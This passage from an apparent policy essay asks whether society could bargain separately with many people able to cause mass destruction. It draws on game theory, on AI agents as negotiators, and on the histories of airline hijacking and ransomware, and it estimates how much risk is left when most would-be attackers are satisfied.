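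The alternative is usually less drastic, though. A holder who turns the officials away can keep his glass and battery in a drawer. He can still threaten people, and everyone else's agreements make him safer without his giving anything up. Compared with that, signing may be a real loss, for instance to a researcher who would have to give up her career or a man who is afraid of his neighbours. The theorem's conditions then look realistic. Holders' demands are also likely to be largely independent, since knowing what one man wants for giving up his laboratory hardly helps to predict what another wants for forgiving an insult.

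Lehrer and Neeman assume that the compensation comes from within the group, but a million holders would live among eight billion people who could pay them. Suppose 1 per cent of the holders would want $1 million each to give up the means, and the rest would want $1,000. If the officials knew who was who, they could pay everyone off for about $11 billion. If they didn't, they could offer every holder $1 million, which would cost $1 trillion. That is about 90 times as much, but only around 1 per cent of a year's world output. So agreement can be very expensive when officials don't know each holder's price, but it is still possible if the highest price is affordable and most of the world can't make the same threat.

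Officials who haggle to save money will meet some refusals. If each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, the chance that everyone accepts is about 99 per cent with ten holders and about 37 per cent with 1,000. With a million holders, officials should expect about 1,000 refusals. The sensible response is to make offers so generous that hardly anyone refuses, but the total cost then becomes a problem.

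### Demands that add up

If a million holders each demand a ten-thousandth of world output, or roughly $11 billion a year, their demands total 100 times everything the world produces. Although $11 billion a year is a huge sum for one person, it is a modest demand from someone who can end civilization, and it would be acceptable if it were the only one.

However many parties there are, a bargaining range exists only if their reservation values add up to less than the prize. As the number of holders grows, the most each could receive shrinks, even though each can still do as much damage. If all world output were divided equally among the holders, ten would get $11 trillion each, a million would get $110 million each, and eight billion would get about $14,000 each, which is the average income.

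Many people demand more than they would settle for, so the demands make agreement impossible only if enough holders would act rather than accept less. If a million holders would each accept a pension of $50,000 a year, the total would be $50 billion a year, which rich countries could easily afford. But if everyone in the world were a holder and wanted that pension, it would cost more than three times world output.

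The government can't settle every demand with money either. One holder may insist that it adopt his religion, and another that it ban the same religion. Any two holders could clash, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of holders. Ten holders make 45 pairs, while a million make about 500 billion. If only one in a billion of those pairs had irreconcilable demands, there would still be about 500 clashes.

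### Holders who come back

A holder whose power lies in what he knows cannot give up that power the way a kidnapper releases a hostage for ransom or a state dismantles its missiles in front of treaty inspectors. After he is paid, he can return for more money next year, perhaps under another name. He can also sell the method to someone else, who will then want an agreement of his own.

Society would therefore have to pay in instalments that stop if he breaks his word. This can work in principle. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government and a rebel group that bargain again in every period, when nobody can enforce their earlier deals. If the government knows how strong the rebels are, and both sides care enough about the future, they can keep the peace indefinitely because each would lose by breaking it.

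The difficulty begins when the government doesn't know how strong the rebels are. In the model, a strong group can survive any amount of fighting, but each period of fighting may destroy a weak one. The government would like to make a low offer that only a weak group would accept. But accepting would reveal the group's weakness, and the government would then offer it less in future. So a weak group will want a large payment up front, which a strong group could also take before going back to war.

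Suppose fighting is worth 10 per period to the rebels, a weak group has an even chance of surviving each period of fighting, and both sides value the next period 90 per cent as much as the present one. A weak group would want an initial payment of at least 39 to reveal itself. But a strong group would take anything over 10 and then resume fighting, so no offer can distinguish the two.

A holder has the same reason to distrust society as a weak group has to distrust the government. By signing, he tells officials who he is and that he is willing to deal, and they may then reduce his payments or arrest him. Fearon notes that the government could sort weak groups from strong ones if it could commit to its first offer. Courts often provide this kind of commitment, but they don't normally enforce promises that someone extracted by threatening mass murder.

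In Fearon's model, the government responds by making offers it knows the rebels will reject, and fighting until it has either destroyed them or become convinced that they are strong. A society can't test holders this way if losing the fight means losing a city, so it has to treat anyone who might be serious as if they are.

More holders means more reopened agreements, even if the risk that any one holder will reopen his stays the same. If one in 10,000 did so each year, a million holders would cause 100 new crises a year.

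### Payments that attract new claimants

Paying one holder also gives other people a reason to make threats. Society could announce that it will never pay, but this would remove that reason only if people believed it.

The economist Reinhard Selten devised a game that shows how hard this is. A company has a shop in each of 20 towns, and one potential competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the company makes 5. If he enters, the company can share the market, and both make 2, or start a price war, and both make nothing. A price war therefore earns the company 2 less than sharing would. Frightening off a single later competitor would gain it 3, so fighting the first few seems worthwhile.

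In the twentieth town, however, there are no competitors left to deter, so the company will share the market. The nineteenth competitor therefore knows that the company has no reason to fight him either, because fighting him wouldn't deter the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

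Trockel (1986) lists later treatments of the paradox, including those by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. These four showed that the threat can become credible again if competitors think there is even a small chance that the company enjoys price wars. A company that doesn't enjoy them will then fight early on to keep competitors unsure.

Society has one advantage over Selten's company. People would keep learning how to make the weapon, so there is no known last claimant to reason backwards from. A reputation for refusing is more valuable the more future claimants there might be. But the company builds its reputation by giving up a payoff of 2 in each of a few towns, whereas a society that refuses a holder who means his threat may lose a city. If he has a pathogen, the society may not survive long enough to benefit from its reputation.

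Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with terrorists. In their model, the government decides how much to spend on protection, and the terrorists then decide whether to take hostages. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that such a pledge works only if the terrorists believe it and neither side is missing relevant facts. The terrorists must also have nothing to gain except concessions, which rules out those who want publicity or martyrdom, and the government must spend enough on protection to make hostage-taking fail.

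When individuals can cause mass destruction, all of these conditions are at risk, but the pledge's credibility is the biggest problem. If terrorists capture someone important enough, the government will regret its pledge and want to negotiate. Sandler and Arce give the example of the Reagan administration, which traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite a policy of never negotiating. Israel had the same policy, but in 1974 it was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot. Governments that gave way in these cases seem unlikely to hold firm when the hostage is an entire city. They could try to bind themselves with a constitutional amendment or heavy penalties for officials who negotiate, but a law that required the government to let a city be destroyed would probably not last long once the threat was real.

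Some evidence suggests that concessions attract imitators. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. It estimates that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. Earlier research on American policy found little evidence that refusing concessions deterred kidnappers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

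If a society pays holders, the total number of claimants depends on how many new ones each payment attracts. If every ten payments bring in five more claimants, ten original claimants will eventually become 20. If every ten payments bring in eight, they will become 50. If they bring in ten or more, the claims will continue until society stops paying or runs out of people able to make them. Kidnappers need hostages, hiding places and accomplices, which limits their numbers, but people with easy nukes would need very little.

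### If everyone knew everyone's price

Several of these difficulties come from what the parties don't know about each other. If officials knew who every holder was and the least each would accept, they could ignore bluffers and avoid overpaying the real holders. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, note that standard models with full information usually predict immediate agreement, even when many parties must all consent.

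Their own model is less encouraging. Several players have to divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, each player can declare that he will reject any share below a minimum he chooses. The declaration binds him only with some probability, because he may find an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which no player can do better by changing only his own) with wasteful delay.

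In the worst of these equilibria, the players demand so much that they can agree only if at most one player other than the proposer is still bound by his declaration. If declarations bind half the time, three players have a 75 per cent chance of agreeing in any round. Ten players have a 2 per cent chance and need about 51 rounds on average, and twenty players need about 26,000. The model also has equilibria without delay, but only when there are few enough players and their declarations are likely enough to bind.

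The delay disappears under any rule short of unanimity. Even when all but one of the players must consent, they agree immediately, because a player who demands too much can expect the others to leave him out. This is a serious objection to the idea that large numbers doom a negotiation. Parliaments with hundreds of members pass laws because the majority can outvote unreasonable members.

But a society can't safely outvote a person who can release a deadly pathogen, because he still has the pathogen if the agreement leaves him out. So full information would let the society find the holders and learn what each would accept, but it wouldn't stop them from committing themselves to incompatible demands or coming back for more.

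### Laws as general offers

Most people have never negotiated terms for not murdering their neighbours. They live under laws that apply to everyone, and they put up with these laws because they are tolerable and the alternatives are worse. A social contract, in the philosophical sense, is also a set of terms that everyone could accept, even if nobody negotiated them. If billions of people can live together this way, it seems odd to worry about reaching a million separate agreements.

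This objection is the strongest, because a general offer avoids most of the obstacles. Officials don't need to find the holders, since a benefit open to everyone reaches the hidden ones too. Holders can't gain by exaggerating their price, because nobody asks for it. The government sets the total cost in advance, so the cost can't reach 100 times world output. Someone who learns how to make a bomb gets nothing extra, so the offer doesn't attract new claimants. A holder also has no private deal to reopen, though he can still threaten to act unless he gets one, so general offers work only if the government refuses to give in to such threats.

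But the terms of a general offer can't suit everyone. If an offer satisfied 99 of the 100 dangerous but persuadable people in the earlier example, the remaining one would still attack about once in 50 years, which is 200 times the target rate. Lehrer and Neeman's theorem suggests that better design wouldn't fix this, because a very large group can't tailor compensation so that nobody loses. Laws get around the problem by binding people who never agreed to them, which works tolerably well when a lawbreaker can kill only a few people before the police arrive.

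Premise (3) is only about separate agreements, so laws don't refute it. But they do show that coming to terms with holders may still be possible even if separate agreements fail.

### AI agents as negotiators

If separate agreements fail because negotiation is slow and expensive, AI might help. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that it could. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents in moments. For example, an agent acting for the parents of a child with asthma could charge diesel lorries a fee to use their street, and a lorry's agent could pay it or choose another route. *The Coasean Singularity*, by a group of economists, similarly predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of doing business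 in consumer markets.

Krier also has an answer to people who hold out for an absurd price. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each homeowner could privately state the least they would accept, and software would turn their answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would be offered the same price, so a homeowner who overstated their minimum wouldn't be paid more and might prevent the deal. People who habitually name enormous prices would pay a tax on the value they claimed.

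This would probably work well for a street, but in a very large group, according to Lehrer and Neeman, the fear of making the deal fail becomes too weak to keep people honest. Paying everyone the same price also means paying everyone enough to satisfy the most demanding member, which is how the bill in the earlier example grew from $11 billion to $1 trillion. A tax on absurd demands requires a government that can collect it, and a government that could make a man with a home-made bomb pay a tax on his threat could presumably take away the bomb.

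Krier writes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and he mentions easy nukes as another case that bargaining can't handle. He leaves both to the state, which he thinks could use the same AI systems to protect people more effectively. So his proposal makes negotiation easier but does little about the other obstacles, which are larger.

An experiment by Imas and Krishnan raises doubts about whether AI agents could even handle the negotiations. Each agent started with one kind of good, wanted another, and could get it only by swapping with others one at a time. Very small groups managed this, but the success rate fell below 50 per cent with only eight to 12 agents. A central planner helped slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much. When Imas and Krishnan gave them money and a common exchange, every agent got what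 it wanted.

The result supports making general offers rather than separate ones. The agents succeeded once they could all trade on the same exchange and no longer had to find a stranger who both had what they wanted and would accept what they had. However, newer models may well barter better, and nobody in the experiment was making threats.

### How far "impossible" is justified

No theorem proves that society can't reach separate agreements with a million holders. Mailath and Postlewaite's result comes closest, but a rich enough majority could still secure agreements by overpaying, and the result doesn't apply if every holder would prefer any settlement to failed talks.

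The better argument is that agreements would have to be far more reliable than human promises are. Suppose the officials somehow found all 100 of the dangerous but persuadable people among a million holders and agreed to their terms without attracting new claimants. If each of the 100 kept his word for 1,000 years on average, one of them would break it about every ten years. When a pathogen could kill billions, it is fair to call a policy that relies only on such agreements "impossible".

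"Fail" is too strong a word for a weapon that destroys one city at a time. Losing a city every ten years would be terrible, but without any agreements a society would lose two a year. Separate deals with the most dangerous holders could save many lives if the government kept the deals secret enough not to attract others. The word is also too strong when there are only a few holders. If nine holders each kept their word for 1,000 years on average, one of them would break it about every 110 years. That rate is still about 90 times the target, but it gives them a long time to find something better.

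## Two tests: aircraft hijacking and ransomware

Individuals cannot yet build nuclear weapons, but individuals and small groups have gained cheap ways to extract concessions before. In the 1960s a person with a pistol and a ticket could take over an airliner. More recently, criminals have learned to use ransomware to lock a company's computers from another continent. In both cases the victims at first made a separate deal with each attacker, so both test premise (3).

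### The hijacking wave

On 1 May 1961 a passenger on a National Airlines flight in Florida walked into the cockpit with a weapon and told the pilot to fly to Havana. This was the first recorded hijacking of an American airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) lists nine attempts on American airliners from 1961 to 1967, and 134 from 1968 to 1972.

| Year | Attempts | Successful |
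|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 17 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 |
| 1970 | 25 | 17 |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 |
| 1972 | 27 | 8 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 3 | 0 |

In these figures, a successful hijacker is one who took control of the flight and reached his destination or objective. Attempts stayed rare for the next two years, with six in 1975 and two in 1976 (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings*, 2011).

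Most of the early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978) reports that 96 per cent of the hijackers in 1969 were trying to get there.

Airlines could easily meet this demand. Airliners carried approach plans for Havana airport and crews had instructions not to resist, according to an account quoted by Rose (2016) in *Can crime be deterred*. Cuba and the United States had agreed in 1961 to return each other's hijacked planes, so an airline that complied lost some fuel and part of a day, while one that resisted might lose everyone on board. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972, with 46 deaths. In Fearon's terms, the bargaining range was wide, and the two sides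 usually settled within minutes.

The airlines also preferred complying with hijackers to searching their customers. When the government set up an anti-hijacking task force in February 1969, the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that would inconvenience passengers (Koerner, 2013, *The Skies Belong to Us*). So the task force's psychologist, John Dailey, went through more than 70 past cases looking for traits that hijackers shared. His profile had about a dozen items, such as paying cash for a one-way ticket. From 1970, the major airlines used it to choose which passengers to check for weapons, and armed marshals began to travel on some flights.

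### Imitators and D. B. Cooper

Each of these settlements was sensible on its own, but they encouraged more hijackings. The best evidence is a 1986 study by Robert Holden, summarized in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005). Holden estimated that, among American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, typically about two months later. Failed attempts in the United States led to no further attempts.

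At that rate, even if every hijacker succeeds, each original hijacking leads to about three more before the wave dies out. Hijackings for money were more contagious. Holden estimated that each success led to two further attempts, so if every attempt had succeeded, each round would have been twice as large as the one before.

Ransom hijackings became more common after November 1971, when a man using the name D. B. Cooper threatened to blow up a Northwest Orient flight, collected $200,000 and parachuted out on the way to Reno. Nobody has found him. Landes counts 17 similar attempts afterwards, with an average ransom demand of over $300,000. Some of these hijackers got the money and jumped, including one who landed in Honduras with $303,000. But the authorities caught or killed all 17, and the 11 who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Aircraft makers also changed the rear doors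 so that nobody could open them in flight. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972.

This fits Holden's estimate that each successful hijacking leads to two more attempts. At that rate, attempts increase only when more than half of them succeed, and in 1972 fewer than a third of all hijackings did. Airlines could therefore pay the occasional ransom without setting off a growing number of hijackings, as long as the police caught most of the people who collected one.

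### What Landes found

The executive order that ended the wave required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically from 5 January 1973. Landes wanted to know how many hijackings this had prevented, and at what cost.

He assumed that potential hijackers weigh what they hope to gain against the chance of being caught, the chance of prison and the likely sentence. Sixteen years of annual figures were too few to test whether hijackings fell as these risks rose, so he used quarterly figures. About half of the quarters had no hijackings, and therefore no arrests from which to measure the risk, so he estimated the missing values. As a check, he also measured the number of days and the number of flights between consecutive hijackings, using the 143 in his data. Both methods showed fewer hijackings when the risks to hijackers were higher.

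Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway, using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that if the fad had been half as strong from 1968 to 1972, there would have been 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings. If the authorities had caught 80 per cent of hijackers instead of 45 per cent, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer. The risks of arrest and prison in the United States also had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they really did reduce hijackings at home.

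He then used the pattern up to the end of 1972 to predict how many hijackings there would have been without screening, if hijackers had remained as likely to be caught as they were in 1972. Landes's model predicted 41 to 60 more than the 11 that occurred between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost calculations match 60.) The lower predictions are probably safer, because they come from versions of the model that allow for the worldwide decline in hijacking.

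Screening added about $194 million to security costs over those years, in 1974 dollars. That was only about 26 cents per passenger, but it was $3.24 million to $4.74 million per hijacking prevented if screening caused the whole drop in hijackings, and up to $9.25 million if it caused only part of the drop. Landes called the costs enormous, and he left out the time passengers spent waiting. On his figures, screening was worth the money only if the average passenger would have paid between $77,000 and $219,000 to avoid being hijacked. Preventing a hijacking that would destroy a city would be worth far more than $9.25 million.

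### Screening or the agreement with Cuba

In February 1973, a few weeks after universal screening began, Cuba and the United States each promised to return hijackers or put them on trial. This took away the hijackers' main refuge, so it could also explain why hijackings stopped.

The two governments could have made this deal much earlier. *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States* (Porat, 2024) describes how Cuba proposed the mutual return of hijackers in August 1961, when many of them were still flying from Cuba to the United States. The United States refused, probably because it didn't want to send back people who had fled Castro. It had even offered asylum to nine hijackers after a guard was murdered on their flight. By the late 1960s most hijackers were going to Cuba and the United States wanted an agreement, but Cuba objected to letting the Americans decide which hijackers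 were refugees and which were criminals. Agreement took more than 11 years, even though there were only two parties, each knew who the other was, and they had a common interest in stopping hijackings.

Porat credits the agreement with significantly reducing hijackings. Dugan and colleagues can't isolate the agreement's effect, because the agreement, metal detectors and a rule requiring police at checkpoints were all introduced within about a month of each other, and their analysis treats the three as a single change.

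Landes's figures suggest that screening mattered much more than the agreement. He attributes about 55 per cent of the prevented hijackings to the risk of being stopped before boarding, which the agreement didn't affect, and the rest to a higher chance of being caught during or after the hijacking. By 1972 only 25 per cent of hijackers were heading for Cuba, so he estimates that about three quarters of this second effect had nothing to do with the agreement. The agreement therefore accounts for at most about 11 per cent of the prevented hijackings, or roughly five to seven.

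The loss of Cuba as a refuge may still have helped reduce hijackings, but it began before the 1973 agreement. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and Dugan and colleagues found that fewer hijackers tried to go there afterwards. News of how Cuba treated hijackers was also reaching the United States, partly from some who had chosen to return. Most hijackers had therefore stopped trying to reach Cuba by the time of the agreement.

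### Which obstacles the airlines met

The airlines had no trouble reaching agreements with hijackers. Most hijackers wanted to be flown to Havana, which was cheap, and flying one there didn't prevent the airline from flying another. Once a hijacker had arrived, he had no leverage to demand more from the airline.

The holders were hard to find, since any passenger might be one. The State Department came close to making a general offer when it announced that it would allow exiles to return to Cuba, according to the Center for Free Cuba's *This Day in Cuban History* (2018). This could remove the motive of hijackers who wanted to go back, but it offered nothing to an American running from the police or to someone who wanted $300,000.

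Private information was also a problem, because crews couldn't tell a real threat from a bluff. Hijackers claimed to have bombs or explosives in 50 of the incidents recorded by the Federal Aviation Administration up to April 1975. The agency classed only six of the devices as real, 26 as alleged and 18 as unknown. Screening helped in a way that bargaining could not, because, as Landes points out, a man's claim to have a bomb is less convincing if he has just walked through a metal detector.

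Bargaining with hijackers failed mainly because new hijackers kept coming forward with demands. Each airline could afford its own settlements, but together the settlements led to many more hijackings. The solution was to search every passenger, which required no agreement with any hijacker.

### Why ransomware victims pay

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock an organization's files, often after stealing copies. They then demand money to restore the files or keep them private. The most recent official American figures are in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), published by FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

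Reported ransomware payments reached a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024. The number of incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476, and the median payment fell only from $175,000 to about $155,000. The drop must therefore have come mostly from the largest ransoms. These figures leave out attacks that no bank reported, and include some payments that people attempted but didn't complete. We can also learn little from them about victims who refused to pay, because only 176 of the 7,395 reports concerned an organization that hadn't paid.

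Suppose a hospital hit by ransomware would lose $2 million if it had to rebuild its records, and the ransom is $155,000. Paying saves it more than $1.8 million. If the payment leads to one more attack that costs someone else $2 million, society has gained nothing. But the hospital still does better by paying, since the next victim will probably be a stranger. Airlines had at least some reason to think about the next hijacking, because it might well involve one of their own planes.

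Ransom payments also support the people who supply attackers. Many ransomware developers rent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom instead of carrying out attacks themselves. FinCEN describes specialists who break into networks and sell the access, and finds that different ransomware groups use the same specialists. So an attacker no longer needs to know how to write the software or break into the network. In terms of the cost curve, each ransom helps pay for tools and services that let less skilled people become attackers.

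### Trying to stop the payments

Since each victim does better by paying, governments have considered restricting ransom payments. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban them for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and require other businesses to notify it before paying. The plan needed new legislation. In the United States, the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis shows scope of ransomware problem* (2025) reported on a bill that would block large ransom payments by financial institutions.

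A ban is a way to make the promise that Selten's company could not make believable. It should be easier to keep for ransomware than for nuclear weapons, because a country can survive if refusing to pay ruins one council's records. It is still hard to keep when the victim is a hospital and patients may die. And if criminals expect an exception for hospitals, they have a reason to attack them.

The British plan would also leave many targets free to pay. Manufacturers, retailers and law firms accounted for 1,127 of the 4,194 American incidents from 2022 to 2024, or 27 per cent. If the British pattern is similar, attackers who lost income from hospitals and councils could turn to these businesses.

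Two American states have tried narrower bans. North Carolina prohibited ransom payments by its public bodies in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. Criminals have continued to attack public bodies in both states, but there might have been more attacks without the bans. The bans are also not a very good test, because a criminal who sends the same malicious email to thousands of organizations may not know or care which of them are in Florida, and he needs only a few to pay.

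### Why prevention has worked less well than at airports

After January 1973, the authorities caught every hijacker of an American airliner for the rest of the period Landes studied. They have not caught ransomware attackers at a comparable rate, even though companies spend heavily on security and the police have broken up some large groups.

A hijacker had to board the plane in person, with a weapon, through a gate where someone could search him. If he failed, he was likely to go to prison for decades. A ransomware attacker can search thousands of networks for a weak password or outdated program. He doesn't have to risk arrest, and if one attempt fails he can try another the same afternoon. The American government could order all the airlines to begin screening on the same day, but each organization has to protect itself against ransomware.

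Ransomware attackers also have a refuge. FinCEN found that a substantial number of the attacks reported in late 2021 appeared to be connected to people in Russia. A government has less reason to stop criminals who leave its own companies alone. Cuba, by contrast, had its own reasons to cooperate against hijacking, since it had lost planes to hijackers and feared that the incidents would become dangerous.

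The police can still do some good. FinCEN links the fall in payments in 2024 to operations against two of the biggest groups, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. Together they received almost $650 million over the three years. But the number of incidents fell by only 2 per cent, so other attackers seem to have largely replaced them, though for smaller sums. FinCEN identified 267 kinds of ransomware in its reports, which suggests that many were available to replace the two the police disrupted.

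Bargaining with ransomware attackers is also harder than bargaining with hijackers was. Victims and attackers haggle over the price, and some attackers demand more after the first payment, because the victim can't be sure that they have deleted their copies of the data. Airlines hardly faced this problem of the holder who comes back. But the attackers' demands don't conflict, since nearly all of them want bitcoin, and the total isn't impossible to pay. The payments reported in 2024 came to about $2.50 per $100,000 of American economic output. That is one reason society has been able to tolerate separate deals for so long.

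### How far the two cases can take us

Both cases support the claim that separate agreements attract new claimants, but not the stronger claim that agreements are impossible to reach. Thousands of victims reached agreements, and most attackers kept to the terms well enough that later victims continued to pay.

These cases teach us only a limited amount about mass destruction because the harms were survivable. American airlines had 134 attempted hijackings in five years, 82 of them successful, before the government required them to search every passenger. During that time, officials could try a psychological profile, then marshals, and see how well each worked. If each successful hijacking had destroyed a city, they would have had no time to do this, and probably little of the government would have been left to require searches.

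Screening was also less effective than a society would need it to be against such weapons. On Landes's estimates, screening and the higher risk of arrest together cut hijackings by a factor of about five or six. The earlier example of a million holders, one of them undeterrable, required a factor of 200. Hijackers adapted too. Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings of flights from the United States in 1980 and 21 in 1983. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) reports nine attempts on scheduled American airliners in 1982, of which three succeeded. Two of the three involved flammable liquid in plastic containers, which a metal detector would not have found. Both planes flew to Cuba, but the Cubans took the hijackers into custody when they landed.

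The hijackers' motives make the comparison even more doubtful. Most of them wanted to reach a destination or get money, and expected to survive. Some were seriously disturbed, and screening seems to have deterred them too, which is mildly encouraging. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 to mental institutions, and two of the 12 caught afterwards, so the disturbed share did not rise when the risk of arrest did. But two cases are very few, and a disturbed person who wants to fly to Havana may not be like one who wants to cause mass destruction.

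Dugan and colleagues found that the measures they studied reduced ordinary hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. The rule against resisting also depended on the hijacker wanting to land somewhere. The hijackers on 11 September 2001 wanted to crash the planes, so crews could not bargain with them by offering a destination.

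## Satisfying nearly everyone

A society that can't reach a separate agreement with everyone who could cause mass destruction might still give people enough of what they want that almost nobody wishes to destroy it. Much of what this would involve, such as ending poverty and sharing power, is worth doing anyway. But the approach can work only if very few people still want to destroy the society.

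### Rewarding threats or including everyone

A government can pay the people who threaten it, or it can offer everyone a decent life and a say in politics, whether or not they threaten it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the problem with paying. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a lot of animals unless Bob gives her money for something he thinks worthless. In an ordinary trade, both of them would be glad to have met, but here Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never turned up, whether he pays or not.

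Paying Alice also encourages other people to make threats, as airlines and ransomware victims found. A general offer mostly avoids this problem. If a man threatens to blow up a city unless the government raises everyone's pension, he gains only the increase in his own, so a selfish person has little reason to try it. But a zealot who wants higher pensions for everyone would get all that he asked for. The Dark Harvest campaigners wanted the government to clean up an island, which benefited many people who had threatened nobody. So a general offer attracts no new claimants only if the government refuses to improve it under threat. But governments sometimes ignore a reasonable complaint until somebody becomes violent about it, and then they must either leave the complaint unanswered or appear to reward the violence.

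A general offer also has to cover the many people who were never dangerous. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion, or 7 per cent of world output, which is a lot to spend to satisfy a few thousand dangerous people.

### What halving the residual achieves

Suppose such a policy worked so well that half of the apocalyptic residual no longer wanted to destroy anything. Bostrom thinks this would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't show his calculation, but the following reconstruction uses his assumptions and produces his figures.

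Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. Devastation in Bostrom's sense could mean about 1.2 billion deaths. That would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, or two if each could kill a billion. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that the number needed is about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

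Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people. In a Type-1 vulnerability, the existing residual is enough to cause devastation, so the number of people needed is between 1 and 1,000, a range of three orders of magnitude. Reducing the residual to 500 helps only if devastation requires more than 500 people. The range from 500 to 1,000 covers log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, so halving the residual removes about 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, of the risk.

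If the range covers k orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 0.3/k of the risk. With a residual of a million people, the range covers six orders of magnitude and halving removes 5 per cent of the risk. With Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, halving removes 7.7 per cent. The same calculation works for larger reductions in the residual.

| Share of the residual removed | Risk removed if it began at 1,000 people | At 8,000 people | At 1 million people |
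|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 7.7% | 5% |
| Two thirds | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 51% | 33% |

Even a policy that won over 99 per cent of these people would leave between a third and two thirds of the risk. It would not reduce the risk from technologies that let a handful of people devastate the world, because at least a handful would not be won over.

The calculation leaves out when devastation happens, so it understates the value of partial success. In Sotos's model, where a single attack ends civilization, a rate of 0.02 attacks a year gives civilization an even chance of lasting about 35 years. Halving the rate extends that to about 70 years. Even if civilization would eventually end without a vaccine or some other defence, the extra 35 years might be long enough to invent one.

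### Where partial success does more

Partial success is also more valuable when devastation takes many separate attacks. If 8,000 people could each destroy a city and did so once in 50 years on average, the world would lose 160 cities a year. Halving their number would save 80 of those cities. Bostrom's estimate counts this as a benefit only if it prevents the collapse of civilization. He is right that collapse would still be likely. He thinks that causing it with easy nukes might require a willing person in each of several hundred cities, and 80 attacks a year would reach that total within a few years. But civilization might withstand eight attacks a year, the number that would remain if the policy won over 95 per cent of the residual.

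The arithmetic is most favourable when the holders are still a small, known group. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only people in a certain type of laboratory can use it. He suggests screening applicants for jobs there more closely. If 10,000 people work in these laboratories and one in a million belongs to the residual, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the laboratories contain such a person. Halving the residual cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent because there probably wasn't a willing holder to begin with, whereas in the earlier calculation hundreds always remained. An employer can also notice when one of 10,000 staff is miserable or furious, which no government could do for eight billion people.

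Contented people might also help by reporting plots. Suppose four people know about a plot, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of telling the police. The plot stays secret 41 per cent of the time. If trust in the government doubled each person's chance of reporting it to 40 per cent, the plot would stay secret only 13 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a policy could work in this way without changing any would-be killer's mind. It would work best against something like Bostrom's five-person team, which has to recruit and keep going for a year. It would do little about a man who makes a bomb at home in an afternoon and tells nobody.

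### Sharing abundance

Wealth is the most obvious thing to offer people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that enormous growth, which he expects AI to make possible, would give rivals much less reason to fight. "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

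Suppose two parties have 50 units of wealth each. If total wealth grows by half, to 150, and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with 15, much less than it started with. But if total wealth grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, the same split gives the other party 10,000, which is 200 times what it started with.

Drexler assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each tenfold increase adds one unit. An even split of the thousandfold growth then adds 3 units for each side, while taking 90 per cent adds 3.26. Even an 8 per cent chance of losing all the new wealth would make trying to take 90 per cent worse than splitting evenly. It would be much worse if the attempt could start a war that destroyed what they already had.

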